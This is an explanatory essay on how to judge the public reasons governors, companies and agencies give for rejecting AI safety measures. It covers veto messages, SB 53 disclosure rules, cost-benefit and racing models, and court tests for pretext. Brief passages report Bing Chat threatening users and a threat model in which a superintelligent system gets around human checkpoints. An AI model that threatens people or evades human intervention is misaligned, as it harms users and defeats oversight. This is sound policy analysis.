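# Published reasons for rejecting AI safety measures, and how to assess them

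## What a published rationale is, and the ways it can fail

A published rationale is the set of reasons a decision-maker gives in public for rejecting, weakening or dropping an AI safety measure, meaning a law, rule, commitment or disclosure intended to reduce harm from AI systems. Governors, company boards, AI developers and public bodies all write them, under very different conditions. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of large AI models adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. He gave his reasons in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), addressed to the members of the State Senate, who could have begun an override. When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, dropped a commitment to pause development in certain circumstances, it explained its reasons on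 its own website, and nobody outside the company could vote on the decision.

Readers of either text want to know whether the reasons are good and whether they are why the decision-maker acted. How much the text helps them find out depends partly on who had to write it and under what rules.

### Frontier models, compute thresholds and safety frameworks

Most of the disputes concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. "Most capable" is too vague for a law, so lawmakers have usually used a compute threshold, which applies a rule to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. California's Senate Bill 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the first training run. Developers can estimate this figure before training starts, when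 nobody can yet be sure what the model will be able to do. But the amount of computation is only a proxy for danger, and the law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition by January 2027 and every year after that.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous. A typical provision commits the developer to act on a test result, for example by withholding a model that can give expert-level help with a biological weapon until certain protections are in place. Several developers wrote such frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 required them from "large frontier developers", those with a frontier model and yearly revenue above $500 million. The law also requires these developers to comply with what they have written.

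### Veto messages

A veto message goes from a governor or president to the legislature that passed the bill. Under the New York Constitution's *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto*, which is typical, the governor returns the bill "with his or her objections", the house where the bill began copies them into its journal, and the legislators reconsider. The California Constitution has the governor return a bill "with any objections", which might allow the governor to return it with none.

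State courts have mostly read such clauses as requiring reasons. In 1991 the governor of Colorado, Roy Romer, wrote "disapproved and vetoed" on six bills and sent letters of explanation only after the deadline. The Colorado Supreme Court invalidated all six vetoes in *Romer v. Colorado General Assembly* (1992), because legislators could learn nothing from those words that they didn't already know from the return of the bills. New Mexico's Supreme Court similarly invalidated ten vetoes in 2018, after the governor had stated her objections over the eleven days following the vetoes, according to Courthouse News' *New Mexico Supreme Court Rejects Rubber-Stamp Vetoes*.

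The reasons have to meet only a low standard, though. The Colorado judges accepted that "it's unfair" would be enough of an objection, and declined to question the "sufficiency, rationality, or validity" of whatever a governor offers. In the South Carolina Supreme Court's *SC COIN OPERATORS ASS'N v. Beasley* (1995), a general wish to cut the budget and return money to taxpayers was reason enough for striking out rules on video slot machines. West Virginia's court had once demanded more and rejected a long veto message as not specific enough, but the Colorado court called that a mistake. So these clauses require governors to give reasons but do nothing to ensure that the reasons are true. That is at odds with one purpose judges have found in the clauses. A Kentucky court, which the Colorado judges quoted, thought a governor must give reasons so that the public could know whether "conscientious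 convictions" lay behind the veto.

In California, a veto message is useful mainly to legislators who want to try again the next year. CalMatters (2024) reported that the legislature had not overridden a governor since 1979, and the lobbyist Chris Micheli told the outlet that legislators usually try to address the objections and reintroduce the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed 183 bills in 2024. CalMatters sorted them by stated reason, counting a bill more than once if he gave several, and found that about 40 percent of the vetoes cited the budget and about 40 percent cited a fault in the policy. Other stated reasons were that a bill was premature, unnecessary, or a matter for local or federal officials. Micheli thought political considerations decided only "a small number" of the vetoes, but that is one insider's impression. Newsom's spokesperson offered no explanation beyond the messages themselves.

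California Globe's *Letting Legislators Off Gently in Veto Messages* documents that governors often praise a bill's intent before vetoing it. Newsom called SB 1047 "well-intentioned" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Because such praise is conventional, it tells us almost nothing about what he thought of the bill.

A governor can also weaken a measure while signing it, and a signing memorandum that states her objections is as much a published rationale as a veto message. Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, her state's frontier AI law, in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed with the legislature to amend it, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier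 AI Developers* (2026), the amendments bring the act into line with California's law.

### Policy change notes

A developer that loosens its safety framework often publishes the new version with a note on what changed and why. It writes this note for customers, staff, regulators and critics at once. Before SB 53, no California law required such an explanation. Now a large frontier developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. New York's act also requires a justification, according to the law firm Davis Polk. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes a frontier AI law that Illinois has since passed, which covers safety frameworks.

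It is uncertain how much explanation this will produce. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that SB 53 does not define "material modification", which leaves the company to judge first whether a change needs explaining. The statute also sets no standard for the justification, so a single vague sentence might satisfy it, much as "it's unfair" would satisfy the Colorado judges.

SB 53 has much broader rules on truthfulness than the veto clauses. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers are also barred from misstating their compliance with their own frameworks. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to impose it. Statements that were made in good faith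 and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

A note that misreported a safety test would clearly fall under the ban. A false account of motive is a harder case. Suppose a company blames its competitors' pace for a change that it really made to meet a product deadline. A court would have to decide whether that counts as a misstatement about managing catastrophic risk. The ban also gives cautious lawyers a reason to cut material from notes, because a shorter note contains fewer claims that someone could call false.

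Analysts disagree about whether anyone will check companies' compliance with California's SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the act's approach as trusting companies to disclose and empowering government bodies to verify. The statute's text is closer to the first account. Companies must send the state incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments, and must keep unredacted copies of redacted documents for five years, but the act sets up no routine audit. *Trust but Verify* itself calls for California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

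### Withdrawal notices and refusals to sign

Public bodies sometimes abandon a measure before it becomes law. The main example is the European Commission, which drafts the European Union's legislation and can withdraw a proposal that the Parliament and the member states' Council have not yet adopted. Its withdrawal notices are short and written for those two institutions, which were already working on the text. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that the Commission must give both institutions its grounds for a withdrawal and, if challenged, support those grounds with evidence or argument.

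An explanation for refusing to sign is the least regulated form of published rationale. When a government stays out of an international declaration, or a company stays out of a voluntary code, a spokesperson or executive may explain why in a press statement or a post. No general rule requires them to. The explanation is for anyone who noticed the missing signature, and it may be only two sentences long.

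### Opposing statements

A shareholder in a listed American company can put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting, such as a request for a report on the risks of the company's AI products. The board may print an opposing statement, which tells the other shareholders why they should vote against the proposal, but it does not have to. The rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, limit the shareholder to 500 words (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The board's statement must not be materially false or misleading. This prohibition covers proxy materials in general, which are the papers a company sends out before a vote, and SEC staff restate it in *Shareholder Proposals*.

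The U.S. Supreme Court considered how that prohibition applies to reasons in *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991). The directors of a bank had urged minority shareholders to accept $42 a share in a merger, which they called a "high" value. There was evidence that the bank was worth more than $60 a share as a going concern, and that the directors had backed the deal to keep their seats on the board. The Court held that directors who state their reasons make two factual claims, one that they acted for those reasons and the other about the subject itself, here the value of the shares. Either claim can be false, and minutes, valuations and other records can prove it.

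But the justices would not allow a lawsuit based on motive alone. A shareholder must also show that the statement misled people about its subject. Otherwise, the justices feared, courts would fill up with suits over the "impurities" of a director's "unclean heart". (The shareholders lost on a different point, because the merger had not legally needed their votes.) An AI company's board might oppose a risk report because it would embarrass management, but write that the company's existing disclosures already cover the same information. If they do, the hidden motive alone does not make the board liable under this rule.

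### Merit, motive and the four verdicts

The Court's two senses match the two questions that readers bring to a published reason, which are whether it is a good argument and whether it explains the decision. A reason can be good on one count and fail on the other. In an invented example, a governor vetoes a bill requiring outside tests of frontier models and explains that the state has no laboratory able to run them. This is true and a serious objection, but she vetoed the bill because a large donor asked her to, and would have done so even if the state had such laboratories. In the next state, a governor vetoes an identical bill, explaining that software cannot hurt anyone unless it controls a robot. This argument is bad, but he believes it, and it is his only reason for the veto.

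Counting laboratories would test her argument, but it wouldn't show whether the donor influenced her. That would take letters, calendars, testimony from aides, or seeing what she does when a laboratory opens and the bill returns. In his case, even complete proof that he was sincere wouldn't make the claim about robots correct. Critics of a veto often refute its reasoning and conclude that the governor was lying, while defenders confirm the reasoning and conclude that the governor was honest. Both conclusions require separate evidence of the governor's motives.

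People often confuse four verdicts on a rationale. It is sound if the argument holds up and the decision-maker acted on it. It is sincere but mistaken if the decision-maker acted on it but the argument fails, as with the second governor. The motives are mixed if the decision-maker acted partly on the stated reason and partly on an unstated one. The rationale is a pretext if the decision-maker did not act on it and it hides the real reason. The last two verdicts concern only motive, so even a pretext can be an argument that everyone should accept.

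Mixed motives are the hardest to establish, because they depend on what would have happened if one of the motives had been absent. A third governor might worry about the laboratories and also hear from the donor. Either consideration alone might have led to the veto, or it might have taken both, and the veto message would be the same in each case.

If the argument for the veto is good, we might not need to know the governor's motive to judge the veto as policy, but we do need it to predict what will happen next. If the governor really vetoed the bill because there was no laboratory, building one should win the governor's signature, and the bill's sponsors would be right to spend a year on it. If the governor vetoed it because of the donor, the sponsors will face a new objection when they return with the laboratory built.

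### Rejections that leave no rationale

Many rejected measures have no published rationale to assess. Newsom vetoed 183 bills in 2024, but CalMatters reported that legislators had already shelved hundreds of others that session, with the state's deficit playing a central part. The shelved bills never reached the governor, so they have no veto messages. The Congressional Research Service (2015) explains that a president can also reject a bill without formal objections at the end of a congressional session, through a "pocket veto" in which the bill dies unsigned and Congress has no chance to override.

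Companies can also keep shareholder proposals from reaching a vote. A company that leaves one off the ballot must notify the SEC and explain its basis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule*. That explanation concerns whether the proposal meets the SEC's rules, not whether it is a good idea. SEC staff will now accept a company's own statement that it has a "reasonable basis" for the exclusion, a change that the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026) criticises.

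Published rationales are a skewed sample, because they come from measures with enough support to force an answer and contain only the reasons somebody was willing to sign. Even if most published rationales were sound, most rejections might not be. The skew also affects comparisons between companies. A developer that never promised to pause never has to explain dropping that promise, so it can look better on this evidence than a competitor that made the promise and broke it.

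## What a sound case for rejecting a safety measure must show

Some safety measures deserve rejection. Whether a published rationale for rejecting one is sound depends on the burdens the measure would impose and the harm it would prevent. Nearly every objection in a veto message or a board's opposing statement is a claim about one of these, and writing both out shows how much evidence the objection needs.

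### The cost-benefit test

Suppose that a measure costs C and lowers the probability of some harm by an amount Δp. If the harm would cost H, the measure prevents an expected loss of Δp × H. It fails the test when

C > Δp × H.

Suppose a rule costs AI developers $50 million a year and is meant to stop criminals from using AI models to bring down a power grid, which would do $100 billion of damage. To break even, the rule must cut the yearly probability of such an attack by 0.05 percentage points, because 0.0005 × $100 billion is $50 million. If it halves the probability from 0.20 to 0.10 percent, it prevents an expected $100 million of damage a year, which is twice its cost. If it only cuts the probability to 0.19 percent, it prevents an expected $10 million a year, which is less than its cost.

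The cost C includes delays in getting products to customers and research that nobody starts, as well as the salaries of compliance staff. The harm H includes deaths, disruption and property damage.

### What each objection has to prove

An objector who thinks the harm is unlikely is setting an upper limit on Δp, since no measure can remove more risk than there is. If the chance of a grid attack is below 0.05 percent a year, the $50 million rule costs more than it is expected to save, even if it works perfectly. The objector therefore needs to give an upper estimate of the probability. The absence of past attacks is weak evidence for such an estimate, because even if the yearly chance were 5 percent, a hundred times the break-even figure, there would be about a 60 percent chance of no attack in ten years.

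Other objectors accept that the danger is real but doubt that the measure would work. They usually point to gaps, such as a rule that doesn't cover the small models attackers could use. But a measure with gaps can still pass. If the starting risk is 0.20 percent a year, the grid rule needs to remove only a quarter of it, so the objector has to show that the gaps leave more than three quarters of the risk in place.

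Anyone who rejects a measure because it costs too much must give an itemised estimate of the cost and a figure for the benefit, since a high cost alone doesn't justify rejection. Readers can also check how accurate past cost forecasts have been.

If an objector proposes a better alternative, the comparison is between the net benefits of the two measures. Suppose the grid rule would cut the risk by 0.06 points, for a net gain of $10 million a year. An alternative that costs $10 million and cuts the risk by 0.04 points has a net gain of $30 million, so it is the better choice if only one is possible. The objector must show that someone will adopt the alternative, and that the two measures could not usefully operate together.

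A related complaint is that work on catastrophic risk distracts from harms that AI already causes. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tested this argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and found its premises largely unsupported. Attention to present harms had held steady or grown while extinction risk was being discussed, and California's governor had signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. Some distraction is possible because attention is limited, but anyone who makes this argument should identify which work received less attention as a result.

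An objection that another body should act is incomplete without an estimate of how likely that body is to act. Suppose a state law would bring a net gain of $50 million a year and a federal law $150 million. Rejecting the state law to wait for Congress makes sense only if passing it would prevent the federal law and Congress is more than one-third likely to act if the state law fails.

The last common objection is that the risk would move elsewhere, so the true Δp is smaller than it looks. In debates over releasing AI models, this is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. It holds that withholding a model achieves nothing because criminals could get a similar one anyway. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, shows that this has to be worked out separately for each group of users. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers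 take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, while ordinary defenders, such as small organisations protecting their own software, take about 1.43 years. After one year, an attacker has a 61 percent chance of having found one and a defender has a 50 percent chance. If the model is equally useful to both, immediate release would therefore add more to the defenders' expected capability. But it would also give nearly the model's full usefulness to casual wrongdoers, who would never have found a substitute. Either release or restriction can be the better choice, depending on the numbers. The objection is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which users would find a substitute and how long they would need.

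### Waiting for better evidence

Objectors often say a measure is premature. This can be a sound argument even when the measure passes the test today, because adopting it now rules out learning more first.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example of a policy that passes the ordinary cost-benefit test but is still worth delaying. Society can spend an unrecoverable $2 billion to end the emissions of a pollutant that builds up over time. Each ton of the pollutant now does $20 of damage a year. In ten years everyone will learn whether the lasting figure is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. The policy passes the ordinary test because it would prevent $2.5 billion of damage. But waiting postpones the $2 billion and gives an even chance of never having to spend it, and these benefits are together worth $1.330 billion. The extra pollution caused by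 waiting costs $1.243 billion, so waiting is better by $87 million.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. When Pindyck halves the rate at which the pollutant decays, from 2 percent a year to 1 percent, the damage from waiting lasts longer and costs $1.492 billion, so acting now is better by $162 million. Greater uncertainty favors waiting. At the original decay rate, if the damage will turn out to be either nothing or $40 a ton, waiting is better by $506 million, because half the time the policy would have been a complete waste.

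Irreversibility can thus favor either choice, since money that nobody can get back is a reason to wait and damage that nobody can undo is a reason to act early. The speed of events also matters. On climate policy, the textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, and that early action becomes more valuable when they learn slowly and a tipping point could come soon.

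Anyone who calls an AI safety measure premature should be able to say what evidence is coming and roughly when, how much of the measure's cost is unrecoverable, and what permanent harm could occur in the meantime. A reporting rule that legislators can repeal next year has little unrecoverable cost, so postponing it gains little.

The argument also assumes that people will still be able to act later. Swoboda and colleagues examine the popular view that humanity will pass several checkpoints before an AI system could threaten it, and can intervene at any of them. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, once asked whether people wouldn't notice such a threat and turn the computers off. (He has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.) Swoboda and colleagues see little promise in the checkpoints that come after a superintelligent system arrives, because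 a system much better than people at planning and persuasion could get around them. If they are right, waiting becomes much less useful once the last checkpoint before superintelligence has passed.

The case for waiting also depends on where the evidence comes from. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that some harms show up only when people use a technology, so delaying adoption also delays the evidence. For example, a technology might bring a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but do damage of 4 in each if it turns out to be harmful, with the second period weighted at 90 percent of the first. If people learned nothing from using it, adoption would make sense only when the chance of harm was below 25 percent. In Gans's model, full use in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful. If society can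 then withdraw it, the limit rises to about 39 percent. If society cannot, immediate full adoption is best only when the chance of harm is below about 15 percent.

Acemoglu and Lensman reach a more cautious conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, where society learns about the risks over time and gradual adoption is best. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits* and find that the best protection against the worst case is a cap on how fast a technology may scale up, revised as evidence arrives. Going slowly now preserves the option of stopping later. "Keeping our options open" can therefore be a reason for or against a restriction, depending on whether the restriction or the technology would be harder to reverse.

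### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Several opponents of AI regulation have asked for more evidence before governments act. In his veto of SB 1047, Governor Newsom wrote that the approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that lawmakers should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks.

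Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that such demands can delay the evidence itself. Companies hold much of it and have reasons not to share it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant threatened some users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. Some evidence also arrives too late to help. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. That history is a reason to look closely at who is asking for more evidence, but it does not show that the evidence on AI is sufficient.

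Casper and colleagues' proposal depends on a distinction between two types of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they go about it, for instance by making them register large models or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 process rules. By their count, the United States had only one fully in place in February 2025, a government AI institute. California's SB 53 has since added some at state level, including incident reporting.

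The cost-benefit test for a rule like this must also count the value of the information it produces, even when that information prevents no harm directly. Suppose a safety measure costs $50 million a year and has an even chance of preventing either $150 million of expected harm a year or none. Adopting it without knowing which is true would gain $25 million a year on average. If incident reports showed which was true, the government could adopt the measure only if it works, and would gain $50 million a year on average. The reports would therefore be worth up to $25 million a year.

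Supporters of evidence-based policy want different things. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", which leaves room for light reporting rules. Casper and colleagues object that the group's research milestones are too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have met them, and that five of the seventeen had industry ties the article did not disclose. Casado's condition is broader and would seem to block even a reporting rule until the research is done.

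Acting on weak evidence can also do harm. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability law. Some patients may have gone without devices that were never developed, and they are harder to count than the victims of a faulty implant. But liability is a much heavier burden than paperwork, so the finding is more relevant to substantive rules than to reporting. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible" without estimating it. If the paperwork in the example above cost $30 million a year, it would cost more than the information was worth.

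### Displacement by less careful developers

A careful developer that stops may leave its customers, staff and influence to less careful ones, which could raise the total risk. Anthropic has used a version of this argument to explain its own decisions. For the argument to hold, the less careful developers must add more risk than the careful one removes by stopping. If they carry on as before, the total risk falls by the careful developer's share.

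A small game shows the difference. A careful developer contributes 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Its rival contributes 3 points at normal speed and 7 points at high speed. A catastrophe would cost the rival $100 billion of its own money, so the 4 extra points of risk give speeding up an expected loss of $4 billion. The rival speeds up only if the extra profit is larger than that. While the careful developer stays in business, the two compete for the same customers, and speeding up would earn the rival only $2 billion more.

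| Careful developer | Rival's extra profit from speeding up | Rival's expected loss from speeding up | Rival's choice | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | $2 billion | $4 billion | Normal speed | 5% |
| Stops, many customers up for grabs | $6 billion | $4 billion | High speed | 7% |
| Stops, few customers up for grabs | $3 billion | $4 billion | Normal speed | 3% |

If the rival can gain many customers when the careful developer stops, displacement makes the world more dangerous, but if it can gain only a few, stopping cuts the risk from 5 to 3 percent. The games differ only in what the rival stands to gain, so a developer that relies on the argument should provide evidence about that, for example on whether its rivals have spare computing power and how easily its customers could switch. It could also argue that rivals depend on its safety research and would become more dangerous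 without it, but then it should be able to identify the research they use.

More detailed models give mixed support. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three competing laboratories that each put half of their computing power into making their models more capable. Gan assumes that the total risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. When one laboratory cuts this research to almost nothing, its rivals slow down too, from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57 percent. A rule binding all three would lower it to 6 percent. The result depends on the size of the prize for commercial leadership. When one laboratory slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a laboratory's other value, and speed up if it is worth less.

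In Gan's scenario, restraint by one laboratory achieves only about 27 percent of what a common rule would. This is a collective action problem, in which each party would gain if all took a precaution but loses if it takes the precaution alone. This problem can excuse a developer for not stopping alone, but it is also a reason to adopt a rule that binds everyone. A developer that cites it to justify continuing needs a separate reason to oppose such a rule.

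Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study when two firms would hold back without any rule. In their model, a disaster ends both firms' profits. Both race if the danger is low, but racing is no longer stable if the danger is high, and the firms pace themselves. In between, either outcome is possible. This is a problem for anyone who claims both that AI is extremely dangerous and that rivals will race regardless, because rivals who agreed about the danger would have their own reasons to slow down. They may not agree, or they may hope to get away with racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most advanced systems. Their earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that slower information about a rival also pushes development further. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* had found the opposite, that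 teams run greater risks when they know more about each other. But the teams in that model choose a level of safety once and cannot respond to each other, which is a poor description of companies that release new models every few months.

A national law would also bind domestic rivals, so an argument against it based on competition has to be about developers abroad. Some officials would regard falling behind a foreign rival as a disaster in itself, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how this fear could lead them to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. The argument then depends heavily on the size of the lead. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need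 about a year to catch up if the leader halted. On those figures, the leader would stay ahead if a safety rule delayed it by two months in total.

### Where the arithmetic stops helping

Estimates of the probability of catastrophic risks differ by more than a factor of ten. Gan collects estimates that run from 75 percent, for a full-speed race to AI that surpasses top human experts, down to medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers, though they do not all cover the same events or periods. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider such estimates meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them. If they are right, opponents of a measure can't argue that the harm is improbable either.

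A break-even figure is still useful here, because each side can use it to see what they would have to believe. In the grid example, if the rule costs $50 million, someone who thinks it would cut the yearly risk by 0.01 points should reject it, and someone who thinks it would cut the risk by 0.5 points should accept it. If it costs $5 million, both should accept it.

Very large harms cause a different problem. If H is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, a $50 million measure breaks even if it cuts the risk by one in two million. No study could detect so small an effect, and almost any proposal would pass the break-even test, including two proposals that contradict each other. For harms of this size, supporters need to show how the measure would lower the risk and why it would not raise the risk in some other way. It can also help to report the risk and the cost separately,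 as Gan does in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, so that readers can decide for themselves whether a measure is worth it. Under one policy in that paper, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

The test also treats a certain loss of $50 million as no worse than a 0.05 percent chance of losing $100 billion. That is reasonable for a government that faces many such gambles and can absorb the occasional loss. It is much less reasonable when a single loss, such as human extinction, would leave no later gambles to make up for it. Homeowners pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss because a fire could ruin them, and the case for precaution is similar. A measure that narrowly fails the test might therefore still be worth adopting if it guards against a harm that nobody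 could recover from. The same caution applies to the measure itself, which would also cause irreversible losses if it delayed a medicine and patients died in the meantime.

Finally, the people who pay for a measure are often not the people it protects. Suppose the grid rule would prevent $100 million of expected damage a year, and a single developer would pay the whole $50 million but bear only a tenth of the damage from an attack. The rule would be worth $10 million to that developer, so its board could correctly tell shareholders that the rule would cost the company more than it saved. The public would still be better off with the rule. The mismatch can also count against a measure whose total benefits exceed its costs. If most of the $50 million fell on small firms whose models could not help anyone attack a grid, a governor would have a fair reason to send the bill back and ask for an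 exemption.

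## How courts and probability theory detect pretext

A governor with a fair reason to veto a bill may still have vetoed it for another reason. American judges often have to decide whether a stated reason was the real one, because federal agencies have to explain their decisions and employers have to defend their dismissals. The agency cases apply the Administrative Procedure Act, which covers federal agencies, and the employment cases apply laws against discrimination, so their rules do not govern vetoes, safety frameworks or a board's advice to shareholders. The cases offer only methods for assessing AI safety decisions, and the judges who developed those methods could often read internal records that the public never sees.

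### Reasons that ignore the obvious alternative

In 1977 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit new cars with passive restraints, which protect people in a crash without any action on their part. Carmakers could install either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The department's road safety agency, NHTSA, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars. But by 1981 carmakers were planning to use automatic belts in about 99 percent, most of which owners would be able to detach permanently. NHTSA cancelled the requirement. It could no longer predict that the rule would raise belt use by even 5 percentage points, and it thought the likely benefit too small to justify a cost of about $1 billion.

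In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, Justice White (1983) wrote for the Supreme Court that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily. An agency normally does so if it relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to pass as a difference of opinion. NHTSA had ignored an important aspect because its statement did not discuss an airbags-only rule, even though it considered airbags effective. Its objection that people would detach the belts justified, at most, removing detachable belts from the list of permitted devices, and carmakers could still have used airbags.

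Lawyers for the carmakers raised objections to such a rule before the Court, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars. White refused to consider these arguments because NHTSA had not made them. The same caution applies when allies of a governor or company offer better reasons after a decision, because those reasons are not evidence of why the governor or company made it.

NHTSA also cited uncertainty. White agreed that an agency may drop a rule because of serious uncertainty, but said it can't merely recite the words "substantial uncertainty". It has to explain what the available evidence shows and, usually, why it is acting before looking for more. In surveys, drivers had used automatic belts more than twice as often as manual ones. NHTSA had grounds for discounting the surveys, but White thought it had overlooked inertia. An automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches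 it, and 20 to 50 percent of motorists already wore belts some of the time. Four justices dissented on this point because they thought the agency had adequately explained its doubts, but all nine agreed about the airbags. Anyone can check whether a statement ignores an alternative by reading it, but it takes expertise to decide whether the statement misjudges one.

White tested only NHTSA's reasoning and did not ask whether it was sincere, although the Secretary of Transportation had reopened the matter in February 1981 because of the car industry's economic difficulties and the final explanation centered on belt use. (The cancellation did not last. A later Department of Justice brief describes the standard as requiring passive restraints in the front seats of new cars.)

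### The census question

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. His only stated reason was that the Department of Justice wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, a law against racial discrimination in voting. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found his reasoning adequate, because he had weighed the Census Bureau's prediction that the question would cut response rates among noncitizen households by 5.1 percent and had explained his choice. But a majority also found that his stated reason "seems to have been contrived".

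The record included more than 12,000 pages of internal material. Ross began working to add the question about a week after taking office, and nothing in the record connected that early work with voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question and saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director approached the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. When they did not help, he asked staff whether Ross could act without a request from another agency. Commerce staff also suggested the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which showed interest only after Ross personally contacted the Attorney General. The Justice Department's letter asking for the question drew heavily on material from Commerce staff and advisers. The Justice Department then declined the Census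 Bureau's offer to discuss other ways to get the data it needed.

The majority found nothing improper in any single step. New secretaries arrive with preferences and look for support, and a court may not reject a stated reason just because the official also had unstated ones, even political ones. But Ross had given only one reason, and it seemed to have played no real part in his decision. The Court sent the decision back for a better explanation without ruling that the question was unlawful. Pretext is much harder to show this way when an official lists six reasons, since a critic would have to show that none of them mattered.

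Justice Clarence Thomas, in a dissent that two colleagues joined, read the same documents differently. In his view, the director might have approached Homeland Security because he thought citizenship data would be useful for immigration policy. The acting head of the Civil Rights Division had drafted the Justice Department's letter, and five other attorneys there had reviewed it. Thomas warned that a judge who already distrusted Ross could connect such facts into "an eye-catching conspiracy web". Several of the details do have innocent explanations. But even on Thomas's account, Ross probably had other reasons first and added voting rights later. His motives would then be mixed, and the public would still not know his original reasons.

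Later documents support the majority's view. *Investigation of Census Citizenship Question* (Maloney, 2022), a memo by the chair of the House oversight committee, describes a legal analysis that a Commerce lawyer wrote for Ross in August 2017 on whether the government could use the question to leave noncitizens out of the count used to divide House seats among the states. In an early draft, the lawyer concluded that this was probably unconstitutional. Later drafts omitted or altered that warning, and the lawyer raised the possibility with a colleague that he was "sugar coating the analysis". Ross had told Congress that his interest in the question had nothing to do with dividing seats. Maloney was a Democrat investigating a Republican administration, and the analysis also covered other possible uses, so the documents make this motive likely but do not prove that it was the only one. The committee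 got them in early 2022, after a change of administration and more than two years of litigation. People who doubt a company's or governor's explanation today may have to wait as long for records that show whether it was the real reason.

### Employers' reasons

Judges in discrimination cases have to rule on motive, because an otherwise lawful reason can hide a forbidden one, such as race or age. The usual order of proof comes from the Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). An aircraft maker had laid off Green, a Black mechanic, who then joined a protest in which drivers blocked the roads to its plant with stalled cars. When he later applied for a job the company had advertised, it turned him down and cited his protests.

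Under the Court's rules, applicants like Green must first show that they belong to a racial minority, that they applied and were qualified, that the employer rejected them, and that it kept looking for people with their qualifications. The employer must then state a lawful reason, and the applicant can try to prove that it is a pretext. Blocking the roads was a lawful reason to reject Green. But the Court wrote that it would be "especially relevant" if the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done something equally serious. Such employees are comparators, similar cases that show whether a decision-maker applies a reason consistently. Courts can examine even an obviously good reason this way. In the Supreme Court's *McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail Transp. Co.* (1976), white employees could sue for discrimination although their employer had dismissed them over a theft of cargo.

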